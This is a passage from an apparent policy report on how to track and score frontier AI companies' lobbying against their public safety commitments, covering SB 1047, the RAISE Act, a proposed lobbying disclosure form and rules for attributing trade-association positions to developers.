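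Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposes three steps: evaluators with employee-level access inside each developer, coordination among companies on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then global coordination. The essay appeared under his own name, but he announced in it that Anthropic was committing to the first step, so it is reasonable to treat the essay as the company's position. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei also calls regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing".

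Altman replied the same day. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called embedded evaluators a great idea and added "we will do the same" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development*, 2026). Musk wrote only "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman made a promise on OpenAI's behalf about one of the three steps. Musk promised nothing for xAI, so the register should record his words as general sentiment and not score them.

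Breaking a promise about practice isn't lobbying, but such promises still deserve a follow-up note in the register. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord. The register should include this dispute as context for anything OpenAI later says about a bill requiring embedded evaluators.

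OpenAI's 9 September request to Congress is easier to use because it names provisions, including independent assessment and incident reporting. Lehane opposed using the request to restrict open models and limited it to the few well-resourced frontier laboratories, so lobbying to exempt a small start-up would be consistent with it.

| Date in 2026 | Entry | Whose position | Lobbying that would conflict with it |
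|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI and Anthropic | Opposing US support for international tools to pace automated AI research |
| 9 September | Call for mandatory national rules | OpenAI | Asking Congress to delete assessment or incident-reporting duties for frontier developers |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | Anthropic | Opposing a requirement for embedded evaluators at frontier developers |
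| 12 September | Altman's reply | OpenAI, as a promise about practice | None on the strength of this entry alone |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic | Seeking a federal law that stops states from going further across the board |

The last entry shows how a position can become more specific. In June Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its own framework. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), by November Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they had obeyed the AI rules. A scorer should judge the draft bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn against the June text, because the November text didn't yet exist.

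OpenAI's lobbying has changed direction more than once. In March 2025, Axios (2025) wrote that leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to projecting confidence about policies for growth. That August, OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" and asked him to harmonise California's approach with national standards. By September 2026, Lehane was endorsing four more California bills and writing that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, although Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch lists OpenAI as having opposed the bill. Lehane's claim fairly describes OpenAI's view in 2026, when it was asking California to strengthen the law. The register should enter the claim under that date and leave the 2025 entry unchanged.

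The four endorsements are weak evidence of lobbying for a different reason. All four bills had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them on the day of OpenAI's announcement, as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported. OpenAI had earlier lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Such late endorsements did little to help the bills pass, but they can set a benchmark for OpenAI's future conduct.

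### Comparing a bill provision by provision

A company's position on a whole bill doesn't show which parts the company wanted to change. On California's SB 1047, Google registered "oppose unless amended," meaning it would work against the bill if nothing changed. Anthropic registered "support if amended," which offered support in return for changes but left open what it would do without them. Meta registered "concerns," which didn't commit it to anything. To interpret any of these labels, a scorer needs the list of amendments the company requested and has to match each one to a provision.

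The Future of Life Institute summarised the reasons the companies gave in 2024. Google argued that pre-deployment evaluations and state oversight could fragment regulation, and it wanted alignment with federal efforts. Meta called the risk assessments and licensing requirements overly broad. OpenAI said third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage, and it warned that the bill could drive advanced research abroad. Meta's original letter is worth reading because the summary mentions licensing, but the bill that reached Newsom didn't require developers to obtain a licence. Either Meta described the bill loosely or the summary is inexact.

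| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | Objection in FLI's summary | Positions stated in 2026, for judging a similar bill now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly audit by an outside auditor | OpenAI, to third-party evaluations | OpenAI and Anthropic want mandatory independent assessment |
| Incident reports | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | OpenAI | OpenAI wants federal reporting rules; Amodei wants serious incidents made public |
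| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation against employees who report serious risks | None | Indirect: both companies say they support SB 53, which protects whistleblowers |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue developers | None | Amodei wants existing civil liability kept; OpenAI's September statement doesn't mention it |
| Preemption | None, since a state bill can't displace other states' laws | Google and Meta preferred federally aligned rules | Anthropic wants a federal minimum; OpenAI wants states to act until Congress does |

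To judge what the companies did in 2024, the scorer needs entries earlier than those in the final column. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he would require independent audits of AI models, and OpenAI's objection to third-party evaluations a year later appears to contradict him. Amodei also recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate in 2023, according to The American Conservative. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's requests softened key provisions of SB 1047. Whether that contradicts Amodei's testimony depends on whether the requests weakened the audit clause or other parts of the bill.

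Scoring each provision separately also shows where companies have not stated a position. A company's support for SB 53 as a whole is weak evidence of its view on the bill's whistleblower protections, since it may accept a clause it dislikes to get the rest. The scorer should mark such a position as inferred and give it less weight than a direct statement.

### When opposition is in good faith

A company accused of misalignment can reasonably reply that it favours regulation but thinks a particular bill is bad. The bill might define its duties so vaguely that nobody could tell whether a developer had complied, or it might burden small companies that pose little danger. Passing a poor law can also leave a legislature less willing to act again, so someone who sincerely wants regulation may do better to block the bill and wait for a stronger one.

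The reply is more convincing when the company announced its criteria beforehand. Lawfare quotes Amodei's advice to "intervene as surgically as possible" and his praise for SB 53 and the RAISE Act for exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. If Anthropic later opposed a bill for lacking such an exemption, it would be applying a principle it had already published. The exemption itself might still not work, and Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that it spares them higher compliance costs.

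A tracker shouldn't accept a company's objection to a bill on trust, because any company can find a fault in any bill. A fair test is whether the company identified the clause it objected to, proposed an equally protective alternative, and supported that alternative when a legislature offered it. A replacement for an audit clause could cost less or use clearer criteria, but the auditor would still have to be independent of the company and report to someone with the power to act.

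Anthropic comes closest to passing this test on SB 1047. It asked for changes, the legislature made some of them, and Amodei then gave the bill lukewarm support. He wrote to the governor that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. It is doubtful that the amended bill was equally strong, because the changes softened it. A scorer would have to compare the two texts and decide whether the later version protected the public as well as the earlier one.

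Google and Meta have a weaker case. Their alternative in 2024 was federally aligned regulation, which Congress had not enacted and still hasn't, so proposing it placed no new obligations on them. Both companies then supported preemption in 2025, when the moratorium before Congress would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. A company that wanted equally strong federal rules had good reason to make them a condition of its support. If either company's letters contain that condition, its preference for federal regulation should count in its favour. Otherwise, the scorer can reasonably treat that preference as opposition to regulation at the only level of government where it was likely to pass.

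The good-faith reply is now harder for OpenAI to use, because Lehane has since promised that the company would back bills that clearly improve safety, even ones it would have written differently. To justify opposing a federal bill, OpenAI would now need to argue that the bill fails to improve safety materially, not just that it has flaws. If Congress never votes on a bill that clearly improves safety, the tracker should record the promise as untested and give OpenAI neither credit nor blame.

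## What a developer should disclose

A scorer can't judge whether Anthropic's requests weakened the audit clause in SB 1047 without seeing the requests, or whether Google and Meta wanted strong federal rules in 2025 without reading what they sent to Congress. Outsiders get these documents only when a legislature posts them, a company chooses to publish them or somebody leaks them. A disclosure standard would have developers publish them routinely.

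Three existing models supply most of the fields. The Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying (2022) mainly covers how a company supervises its lobbying and deals with its trade associations. GRI 415, now under revision, is a reporting standard on political contributions. The CPA-Zicklin Index scores American companies on how open they are about their election spending. None requires a company to disclose which clause of which bill it wanted to change, so a standard for AI has to add that requirement.

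### The Global Standard's 14 indicators

Three investors developed the Global Standard: the Church of England Pensions Board, the Swedish pension fund AP7 and BNP Paribas Asset Management. The Church of England's *New global standard on responsible climate lobbying* reports that two public consultations drew more than 220 responses from 19 countries. Dawson, in *Global standard on responsible climate lobbying launches*, says the standard works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company that misses an indicator has to say why.

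*Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action* (Hodgson and Rembert, 2022) goes through the 14 indicators with examples from more than 70 companies. Hodgson and Rembert wrote the guide for the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors. The middle column below summarizes their account, and the right-hand column adapts each indicator to AI.

| | On climate, a company should | For a frontier developer |
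|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commit publicly to lobby in line with the Paris Agreement | Commit to lobby in line with its own stated safety positions |
| 2 | Apply the commitment worldwide and to every part of the business | Keep, and include the parent company |
| 3 | Extend the commitment to indirect lobbying | Keep |
| 4 | Make the board responsible for oversight | Keep, naming lobbying on AI rules |
| 5 | Make a senior manager responsible for daily practice | Keep |
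| 6 | Review direct and indirect lobbying every year | Keep, and update bill positions during the year |
| 7 | Set up a process for consulting stakeholders about its lobbying | Make optional |
| 8 | Deal with associations that lobby against the Paris goals | Keep, with stated positions in place of the Paris goals |
| 9 | Publish a detailed annual review | Keep |
| 10 | Report what it did about each conflict | Keep |
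| 11 | Lobby for policies that serve the Paris goals | Leave out |
| 12 | List every association that lobbies on climate | Keep, for AI |
| 13 | Disclose all fees paid and active roles held | Keep, with a low threshold |
| 14 | Assess the effect of its positive lobbying | Keep the list of positions, drop the assessment |

The governance indicators transfer to AI developers with little change, but the Paris goal does not. Replacing it with the company's own positions makes the first commitment weak for a developer that has stated few. The tracker's outside benchmark can make up for this, and a company can fill in a disclosure form without accepting that benchmark.

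Indicators 11 and 14 depend most on an agreed goal, which AI lacks. Asking a developer to campaign for particular AI rules would turn a disclosure standard into a test of the developer's politics, and a company that disliked the rules could refuse to fill in any of the form. Carnstone's *The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020) is a useful precedent because it applies to companies and campaign groups in any country and isn't built around a climate target.

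Hodgson and Rembert found no company that met all of Indicator 2, although it looks easy to meet. Companies did not make clear which subsidiaries, countries and joint ventures their policies covered. This matters a great deal for AI because Google does the lobbying for Google DeepMind. A form that covered only Google DeepMind would be technically accurate but nearly blank. The reporting entity should therefore be the whole corporate group, and the form should list anything left out.

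### GRI 415 and the CPA-Zicklin Index

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) writes standards that companies around the world use for sustainability reports. Under one of these, GRI 415 (2016), companies mainly disclose the total value of their political contributions, in money or in kind. The Good Lobby's *Scorecard GRI 415* (2024) notes that they should also name the significant issues on which they lobby. These disclosures show little more than that a company is politically active.

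A draft replacement, which GRI (2026) opened for comment until 10 April, goes much further. It has three disclosures:

- PP-1: the policy areas on which the company lobbies, its position in each, and any difference between that position and its public commitments.
- PP-2: how the company checks that its positions, its lobbying and its associations' positions agree, and how it deals with conflicts.
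- PP-3: its activities in each policy area, the type and region of the people or bodies it engaged, and what it spent.

GRI's *Topic Standard Project for Economic Impact* schedules the analysis of comments for the first half of 2026, and the final wording could differ from the draft.

The last part of PP-1 is the most useful part of the draft for this purpose because it requires the company to state where its lobbying position departs from its promises. But the draft only requires companies to report their lobbying by policy area. A developer could name "frontier AI safety" as its policy area, "support for effective federal regulation" as its position, "state legislators, Illinois" as the people engaged and $500,000 as the cost. It would probably have met the requirements without revealing whether it wanted the audit clause kept. *Corporate lobbying impacts*, by GRI researchers Perez Ludena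 and Ozdemir, lists a stricter recommendation from civil society groups that lobbyists should disclose every bill they try to influence and their position on each.

The draft also applies only to companies that decide public policy is a "material" topic for them, meaning one of their most significant impacts. An AI standard shouldn't leave that choice to the developer. But two of GRI's general rules are worth copying. A company that withholds information must say what it withheld and why. And a company that doesn't have the policy or committee a disclosure covers can comply by saying so, which is more informative than leaving the item blank.

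The CPA-Zicklin Index comes from the Center for Political Accountability (CPA), an American nonprofit, and the Zicklin Center at the Wharton School. It gives large listed companies points for disclosing election-related payments, publishing a policy on them and having the board oversee them. Editions from the early 2020s had 24 indicators worth 70 points, which the CPA converted into a percentage. The causes a company pays for don't affect its score, which is right for a measure of disclosure. But the index doesn't cover positions on bills, and it excludes developers without publicly traded shares.

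### Positions and letters

The form has eight fields. In the tables that follow, the entries describe an imaginary developer and an imaginary House Bill 12.

| Field | An entry that passes | An entry that fails | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill positions | House Bill 12, version of 3 March: oppose unless amended. Asked to replace "annual audit" in section 4 with "audit before each major release". Sponsor declined on 20 March. Neutral since 2 May. | We engaged constructively with state legislators on AI. | Compare it with registered positions, hearing records and the sponsor's recollection |
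| Letters and submissions | Full text of the letter of 5 March to the committee chair, with the proposed wording attached | A blog post summarising the company's principles for good regulation | Compare it with the recipient's copy |

A company's stated position on a bill is useful only if the company also discloses the changes it asked for, showing the original wording and its proposed wording. It should also explain its reason in a sentence or two. If it later says it opposed the bill in good faith because of a particular fault, readers can check whether it identified that fault at the time.

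The entry should stay open until the governor or president has signed or vetoed the bill, because some of the most effective lobbying on the RAISE Act came after the legislature had voted. The field also needs to cover executive orders and agency decisions, since the White House has pursued preemption through both. It should include any draft bill the company gives to legislators, so Anthropic's draft would have been listed on the day it reached the first congressional office.

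Developers should also report inaction by entering "no position, no contact with officials" for each major frontier AI bill on which they did nothing. A silent company such as xAI would need to write only one line per bill. The entry would also be a specific claim that a single letter or meeting record could disprove.

The second field covers letters, written testimony, consultation responses and proposed amendments. Companies should publish these in full, because a summary lets them choose which requests to mention. For meetings, they need only disclose the date, the office visited, the bill and the request. The next stage of the work, gathering evidence that companies don't publish, covers how outsiders can obtain officials' copies of the documents.

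### Money and the people it pays

| Field | An entry that passes | An entry that fails | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by jurisdiction and issue | Illinois, frontier AI safety, second quarter: $180,000, of which $120,000 was staff time and $60,000 outside firms. Method attached. | $3 million on federal lobbying, covering AI, tax and energy | Compare the totals with official registers |
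| Lobbyists and firms | Names of each lobbyist and firm, the bills they worked on, and any public office they held in the past five years | We retain outside advisers where appropriate. | Search the registers and the firms' client lists |
| Memberships and payments | Association A: $400,000 in dues and $250,000 for its AI campaign. Our vice-president sits on its board. | A page of association logos | Compare it with the association's member list and filings |
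| Advocacy and election groups | Recipient, date and amount of each payment, its purpose, and the yearly total | We support organisations that promote responsible AI. | Compare it with election filings and the recipient's reports |

In a 2017 study cited by Perez Ludena and Ozdemir, the research group InfluenceMap found that 35 of 50 influential companies had lobbied to delay or weaken climate policy. Spending totals alone wouldn't have been enough to identify those companies. Totals are still useful because they show how much a company cares about a bill. If a company spends $2 million lobbying on a law's amendments, that shows its priorities better than a one-sentence endorsement of the law does.

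Splitting lobbying spending by jurisdiction matters more for AI than for many subjects, because the states have passed the main laws. State lobbying made up a quarter of the $5.6 billion spent on registered lobbying in the United States in 2023. A developer that published only its federal figure could leave out its lobbying on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

Companies must also explain how they calculated each figure. Shell says, in a passage reproduced by Hodgson and Rembert, that its EU lobbying total includes staff, office costs and the estimated share of association fees that goes to lobbying. Its US total covers only direct lobbying, so it would be a mistake to add or compare the two totals, even though they have the same label. Companies must also list advertising separately, because its classification varies. The Global Standard counts advertising and social media campaigns as indirect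 lobbying, while people in Europe often treat a company's own campaign as direct.

The field for lobbyists should include anyone the company pays to shape AI policy, even if the law doesn't require them to register. Otherwise a developer could move its most sensitive work to a communications firm and the field would still look complete. The field should also record any public office these people have held, because GRI lists the movement of people between companies and government as a form of political engagement.

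ExxonMobil lists the organisations that reported any of ExxonMobil's funding as lobbying expenses, but only for the United States. Shell discloses more about roles, naming the boards and committees on which its people sit. A developer should do both. The scorer then decides whether an association's position counts as the company's own, so the form only needs to include the facts.

Payments to advocacy groups are harder to follow because the groups may pass the money on. Hodgson and Rembert report that the CPA recommends companies make such groups agree to report how they spent the money on politics, including the recipients and the amounts. The company can then publish the report. The company should also disclose payments in kind and say how it valued them. For an AI developer, these could include free use of its models by a campaign group or think tank.

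Anthropic's $20 million payment to Public First Action shows what a real entry would look like:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payer | Anthropic, from company funds |
| Recipient | Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that override state AI rules |
| Amount | $20 million |
| Total to the same recipient | At least $40 million by October 2026, according to Reuters |
| Dates, conditions and approving executive | For Anthropic to complete |
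| How the group spent it | For Anthropic to complete, from the group's report |
| Related stated position | Opposes preemption without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework |
| Possible conflict to explain | The preemption clause in the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn |

The fourth line is included because a single payment can be misleading. The last line lets Anthropic put its explanation of the clause next to the payment, and is not an accusation.

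Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future would not appear as an OpenAI payment. The form could include a separate line, marked as personal, for large political gifts by the executives who approve the company's lobbying. This line would cover only gifts that are already public under election law.

### Who is responsible, and the annual review

| Field | An entry that passes | An entry that fails | How an outsider can check it |
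|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible executive and board committee | The head of policy approves each bill position. The board's safety committee reviewed AI lobbying on 12 February and 9 September. | The board oversees risk. | Read the committee's charter and ask a director |
| Annual alignment review | Association A opposed House Bill 12's audit clause, which we support. We objected on 4 April, published the letter, and will leave by 31 December if it doesn't change its position. | We don't always agree with our associations on every issue. | Compare the conflicts listed with the tracker's own evidence items |

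Naming an executive gives outsiders someone to question when a lobbyist in one state contradicts the company's testimony in another. The board committee's job is to find conflicts that the policy team doesn't want to find, such as one between a safety promise and a successful lobbying campaign. If the board has a safety committee, that committee should do this work, because its members already know what the company has promised.

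The entry has to mention lobbying on AI rules specifically. Boards often supervise a subject and the company's lobbying on it separately, or not at all. Hodgson and Rembert cite data from the firm ESGAUGE on 278 large American companies with a board committee for environmental issues. Only two of those committees also oversaw lobbying, and none reported overseeing climate lobbying. The We Mean Business Coalition's *Corporate Advocacy Template* (2025) advises companies to consider a new board committee for this purpose, though for most developers a paragraph in an existing committee's charter should be enough.

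In the annual review, the company compares its lobbying with its positions. Sullivan, Black and colleagues argue that a company whose lobbying departs from its public position should explain the discrepancy. An explanation alone would let a company report the same conflict every year, so the review also needs to record what the company did. The Global Standard, as quoted in Trellis' *This is what ‘responsible’ climate lobbying looks like*, lists escalating responses to a trade association: challenging it in public, withdrawing funding, and suspending or ending membership. A company should say in advance when it would take each step, because without a date "continuing to engage" can last indefinitely.

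The review must compare actions, since general statements nearly always agree. Hodgson and Rembert report that companies called the US Chamber of Commerce aligned because it had made supportive statements about the Paris Agreement. Investors looked at five years of its policy record and found that it had consistently opposed major climate measures. An AI association could easily support "responsible innovation" in every press release while opposing every bill that requires an audit.

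Companies that assess their own lobbying will tend to be generous. Of more than 60 companies that had published climate lobbying reports, only about six had hired an outsider to audit them. A tracker can do some of this auditing. InfluenceMap's *Assessment of Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Disclosures* (2024) describes how its analysts compare each company's report with their own database of letters, consultation responses, press reports and executives' statements. A company gets the top mark for disclosing its direct lobbying if its report omits no more than one item of "material evidence", meaning consistent or strategic engagement on a specific policy. A report with two or more omissions gets the middle mark, and one with only general statements that mention no particular policies gets the lowest.

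That method suits AI developers well, except that it allows one omission. An oil company may lobby on dozens of climate policies, so one gap hardly matters. But a developer active on the six measures described earlier could report five, leave out preemption, and still get the top mark. A developer that leaves out any position on a major frontier AI bill should fail the field, unless it corrects the omission promptly when the tracker's staff ask.

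### What the companies publish now

The older companies, Google, Microsoft and Meta, have for some years listed their trade associations and their political contributions in the United States. The newer ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, have disclosed more about policy, publishing detailed accounts of the rules they want. None of these disclosures show what a company asked for on each bill.

| Company | Published by the company | Learned from other sources | What the form would add first |
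|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Lists of associations and political contributions | "Oppose Unless Amended" on SB 1047; the CCIA's opposition to state bills | What it told the CCIA about those bills |
| Microsoft | Lists of associations and political contributions | The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't cover it | Its position on each of the six measures |
| Meta | Lists of associations and political contributions; a statement on SB 53 after passage | "Concerns" on SB 1047; the CCIA's opposition to state bills | The changes it wanted to SB 53 before passage |
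| OpenAI | Its 2025 letter to Governor Newsom; its 2026 request for federal rules | Opposition to SB 53; lobbying of EU officials in 2023 | The dates and reasons for its changes of position |
| Anthropic | Its June 2026 policy framework | The text of its draft federal bill; late changes to SB 315 that addressed its concerns | Draft bills and amendments, as it submitted them |

No company clearly leads on these fields. Google's lists would help someone trace money to associations, but they contain nothing about SB 1047. Anthropic's framework is an excellent benchmark for its lobbying but doesn't record the lobbying itself.

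All five could improve quickly by putting the information they already have in one place. Hodgson and Rembert found that investors were most frustrated by companies that scattered information across many pages, chose flattering examples, relied on stock phrases or left readers to fill in the gaps. Choosing flattering examples is the hardest of these to detect, because a page that lists only the bills a company supported can be accurate and still mislead readers about its overall record.

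### Confidentiality, cost and candour

Companies will object that legislators and lobbyists can't negotiate in public. A developer might offer to accept audits in return for a longer deadline, and might not make the offer if legislators in other states could read it the next day and use it as the starting point for their own negotiations. Bill sponsors also share drafts in confidence. The objection is fair for the text of an offer, but much weaker for the company's position on the bill, which legislators and voters need to know before the vote.

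The form can set different deadlines for the two. A company would publish its position within seven days of telling an official, and the wording it requested within 30 days of the final signature or veto. Federal bills can sit in committee for a long time, so the delay should never exceed six months. In the meantime, the company would follow GRI's rule on omissions and list what it was withholding, for example "two proposed amendments to the FRONTIER Act, due by 1 June". The drawback of the delay is that readers would see some amendments only after they had become law. Some technical details, such as how a model could help somebody make a weapon, should stay out of the public version permanently, with the redaction marked.

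Small firms object that a company with two policy staff can't divide its spending by state and issue every quarter, and that a heavy form would favour the large developers that can afford to complete it. The standard could address this by using the revenue threshold in the New York law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would complete all eight fields, and smaller ones would report only bill positions, letters, and payments to advocacy and election groups. The payments need to be included because a young laboratory can have little revenue but a great deal of investors' money.

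A $10,000 disclosure threshold would also spare companies from listing every conference sponsorship. It should apply to the yearly total for each recipient, because otherwise five payments of $9,000 would leave $45,000 unreported. Investors focused on climate lobbying want no threshold, but a low one would omit little information. Companies can also reuse existing disclosures, since GRI lets them link to information they have published elsewhere, and the We Mean Business Coalition points out that EU reporting rules may already require some companies to disclose lobbying.

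The most serious objection is that disclosure could make engineers less candid with governments, or lead companies to send lawyers in their place. Governments depend on developers for technical knowledge, so an engineer who thinks a proposed safety test is useless should be able to tell an agency so without worrying about how the remark will look in a tracker. The form should therefore exclude incident reports, security warnings and answers a regulator has compelled, and it should never require minutes or the names of junior staff.

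A developer should disclose requests to change a bill or rule, but not technical explanations. If an engineer tells an agency that a test doesn't measure what the agency thinks it measures, the company reports nothing, but if the company recommends deleting the test from a bill or rule, it reports the recommendation. Companies will be tempted to present requests as technical advice, and the officials who attended the meeting are the people most likely to notice. Disclosure will probably still prevent some useful conversations, and nobody will be able to count them. Limiting the entry to the date, the office, the bill or rule, and the request reduces that loss while still showing what the company wanted changed.

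## Trade associations and other groups that lobby for developers

On 25 August 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Governor Hochul to veto a New York bill requiring warnings on generative AI systems. CCIA (2026) wrote in its own name, as the representative of "a broad cross-section of communications and technology firms". No member had to sign the request, but a veto would spare all of them the requirement.

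Companies pay trade associations partly to lobby for them. TechNet tells prospective members in *Our Story* that its teams lobby federal and state policymakers on their behalf. As AI companies grow, they want such groups for support and "to fight off any bills they don't want", according to Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024). A developer can therefore publicly call for independent audits while paying dues to an association that lobbies against an audit clause. If the developer stays silent and legislators delete the clause, it avoids the audit without having opposed it.

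Membership alone doesn't prove that the developer wanted this result. An association lobbies on many subjects for many companies, and a member may disagree with a position or never have heard of it. Hodgson and Rembert report that almost every company that investors spoke to stayed in groups that worked against its climate goals because those groups offered other benefits, such as help with trade or tax policy.

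Anthropic has a similar reason to value TechNet. In 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech* (Lee, 2026) reports that TechNet, the CCIA and the Information Technology Industry Council filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic could sincerely want audits and still think that kind of help was worth the dues.

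Members also differ in what they will endorse under their own names. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes TechNet, Meta and Microsoft, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, although all three have had ties to TechNet. TechNet's support is therefore poor evidence that these three companies supported the framework, though their absence from the list doesn't show that they opposed it.

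### The main groups and their members

To attribute an association's letter to a developer, a tracker needs a record of who belonged on the day the association sent it. This is difficult because many public membership records are old or undated. TechNet announced OpenAI and Anthropic as new members in separate, undated notices. An April 2025 copy of TechNet's Executive Council list includes Kent Walker, who runs Google's global affairs. For Meta's membership of TechNet, the available record is Tech Oversight's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), which relies on a member list that the campaign group checked in January 2022.

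Two other associations matter for the RAISE Act. NetChoice represents online businesses. CCIA's court filing *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023) lists Meta and Google's YouTube among NetChoice's members. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents makers of business software. Chon's *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (2024) reports that OpenAI joined in July 2024.

| Group | What it is | Developers with a documented tie | Date of the evidence |
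|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Association of technology and communications firms, active in Washington, the states and Europe | Google, Meta | July 2026 |
| TechNet | Network of technology executives that lobbies in Washington and the states | Google, with an executive on the council; Meta; OpenAI; Anthropic | Google April 2025; Meta January 2022; the others undated |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology industry group | None confirmed | None |
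| Tech:NYC | New York technology trade group | Meta, as co-founder; Google, through unspecified ties | July 2025 |
| AI Alliance | Open-source AI coalition with a fee-paying advocacy association | Meta | July 2026 |
| NetChoice | Association of online businesses | Meta; Google, through YouTube | October 2023 |
| BSA | Association of business software makers | OpenAI | July 2024 |

The AI Alliance's advocacy association has changed its name to the Open Source AI Association, so a search under one name could miss letters sent under the other. The AI Alliance lists Meta and IBM among its members. The entry for Chamber of Progress should stay blank until someone obtains a dated list of its funders. xAI doesn't appear in the table, which means only that no tie has been found.

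Companies could easily remove most of this uncertainty by publishing a list of their trade associations. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has a web page that does this and includes the CCIA. Such a page would show which associations a company belonged to, though it wouldn't satisfy the disclosure form, which also requires payments and roles. Until developers publish these lists, a tracker should save a dated copy of an association's member list each time it records one of that association's letters.

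### Who opposed the RAISE Act

The associations opposed New York's bill in stages. R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is a joint letter of 12 May 2025 to the leaders of both chambers. The eight organisations and one individual who signed it objected to annual independent audits, liability for other people's misuse of a model, and fines tied to a developer's spending on computing. TechNet and Tech:NYC did not sign the letter.

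The AI Alliance wrote separately on 10 June. It argued that developers of open models can't control what others do with their models, and that the amount of computing used in training is a bad proxy for risk. It also warned of a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York (AI Alliance, 2025). The legislature passed the bill two days later.

On 17 June the CCIA and NetChoice each asked Hochul for a veto. CCIA (2025) focused on liability for uses that developers can't predict or control. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) gave five objections for NetChoice, including a patchwork of state rules and compelled speech. None of the five concerned audits, although NetChoice had signed the May letter criticizing them. NetChoice probably dropped that objection because the audit clause had been removed, so the tracker should record the date and bill version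 for an association's position, as it should for a company's.

| Date in 2025 | Act | Groups with a documented developer tie | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Joint letter to legislative leaders | CCIA, NetChoice, BSA | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| 10 June | Letter to legislative leaders | AI Alliance | Meta |
| 17 June | Veto request | CCIA | Google, Meta |
| 17 June | Veto request | NetChoice | Google, Meta |
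| June or later | Veto request | Tech:NYC | Meta, Google |

Chamber of Progress signed the May letter and wrote to Hochul, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, had the largest documented spending. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The AI Alliance spent much less on its own advertising, an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 in a month, according to Field (2025) in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Andreessen Horowitz isn't a frontier developer, so a tracker shouldn't assign the network's spending to one without evidence that a developer contributed.

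Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to lower the penalties and replace a threshold based on computing costs with one based on revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The associations had complained about the fines and the use of computing as a measure. But Hochul also wanted to match California's law, so these changes don't prove that any particular letter worked.

OpenAI joined BSA the year after Altman's Senate testimony in favour of independent audits, and ten months later BSA signed a letter objecting to them in New York. BSA's position conflicts with Altman's testimony, but the public record does not show what OpenAI told BSA. OpenAI may have agreed with BSA, since it had criticised third-party evaluations in SB 1047. It may equally have objected in private or paid no attention.

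A developer could also have negotiated constructively while its association tried to stop the bill. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the act, told Transformer that he had given leading AI companies early drafts and received "very substantive engagement" from some groups. If one of those companies later discloses its comments, the tracker should record them as direct lobbying, in a separate entry from the association's veto request.

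### Attributing a group's position to a developer

The Future of Life Institute's entries on the RAISE Act show why a tracker needs fixed rules for attributing an association's lobbying to its members. In July 2025, the institute wrote that Meta had opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups", but only that groups "with ties to" Google DeepMind had opposed it. Both entries included the CCIA's veto request as evidence, and both companies had ties to the CCIA. Meta had more ties overall, but a letter from an association should produce the same kind of entry for each member.

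Both entries describe indirect lobbying, but they differ in how confidently a tracker can attribute the group's position to the developer. The rules below set that level of confidence, and the numerical weights are given later with the scoring method.

| Developer's tie when the group acted | What the tracker should infer | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for this particular campaign | The developer supported the campaign | Proof that the group used the money for something else |
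| Held a board or executive council seat | Probable support | Evidence that the developer voted against the position, or that the board doesn't decide positions on bills |
| Founded the group | Probable support if it still helps to fund or govern the group; otherwise nothing | Evidence that it has left |
| Paid at least a tenth of the group's income in dues | Probable support | Public dissent |
| Was an ordinary member | No view of its own; record that its association opposed the bill | A letter, payment or statement showing what the developer wanted |
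| Dissented in public | The position it stated; keep the membership and payments visible | A later payment for the same campaign |

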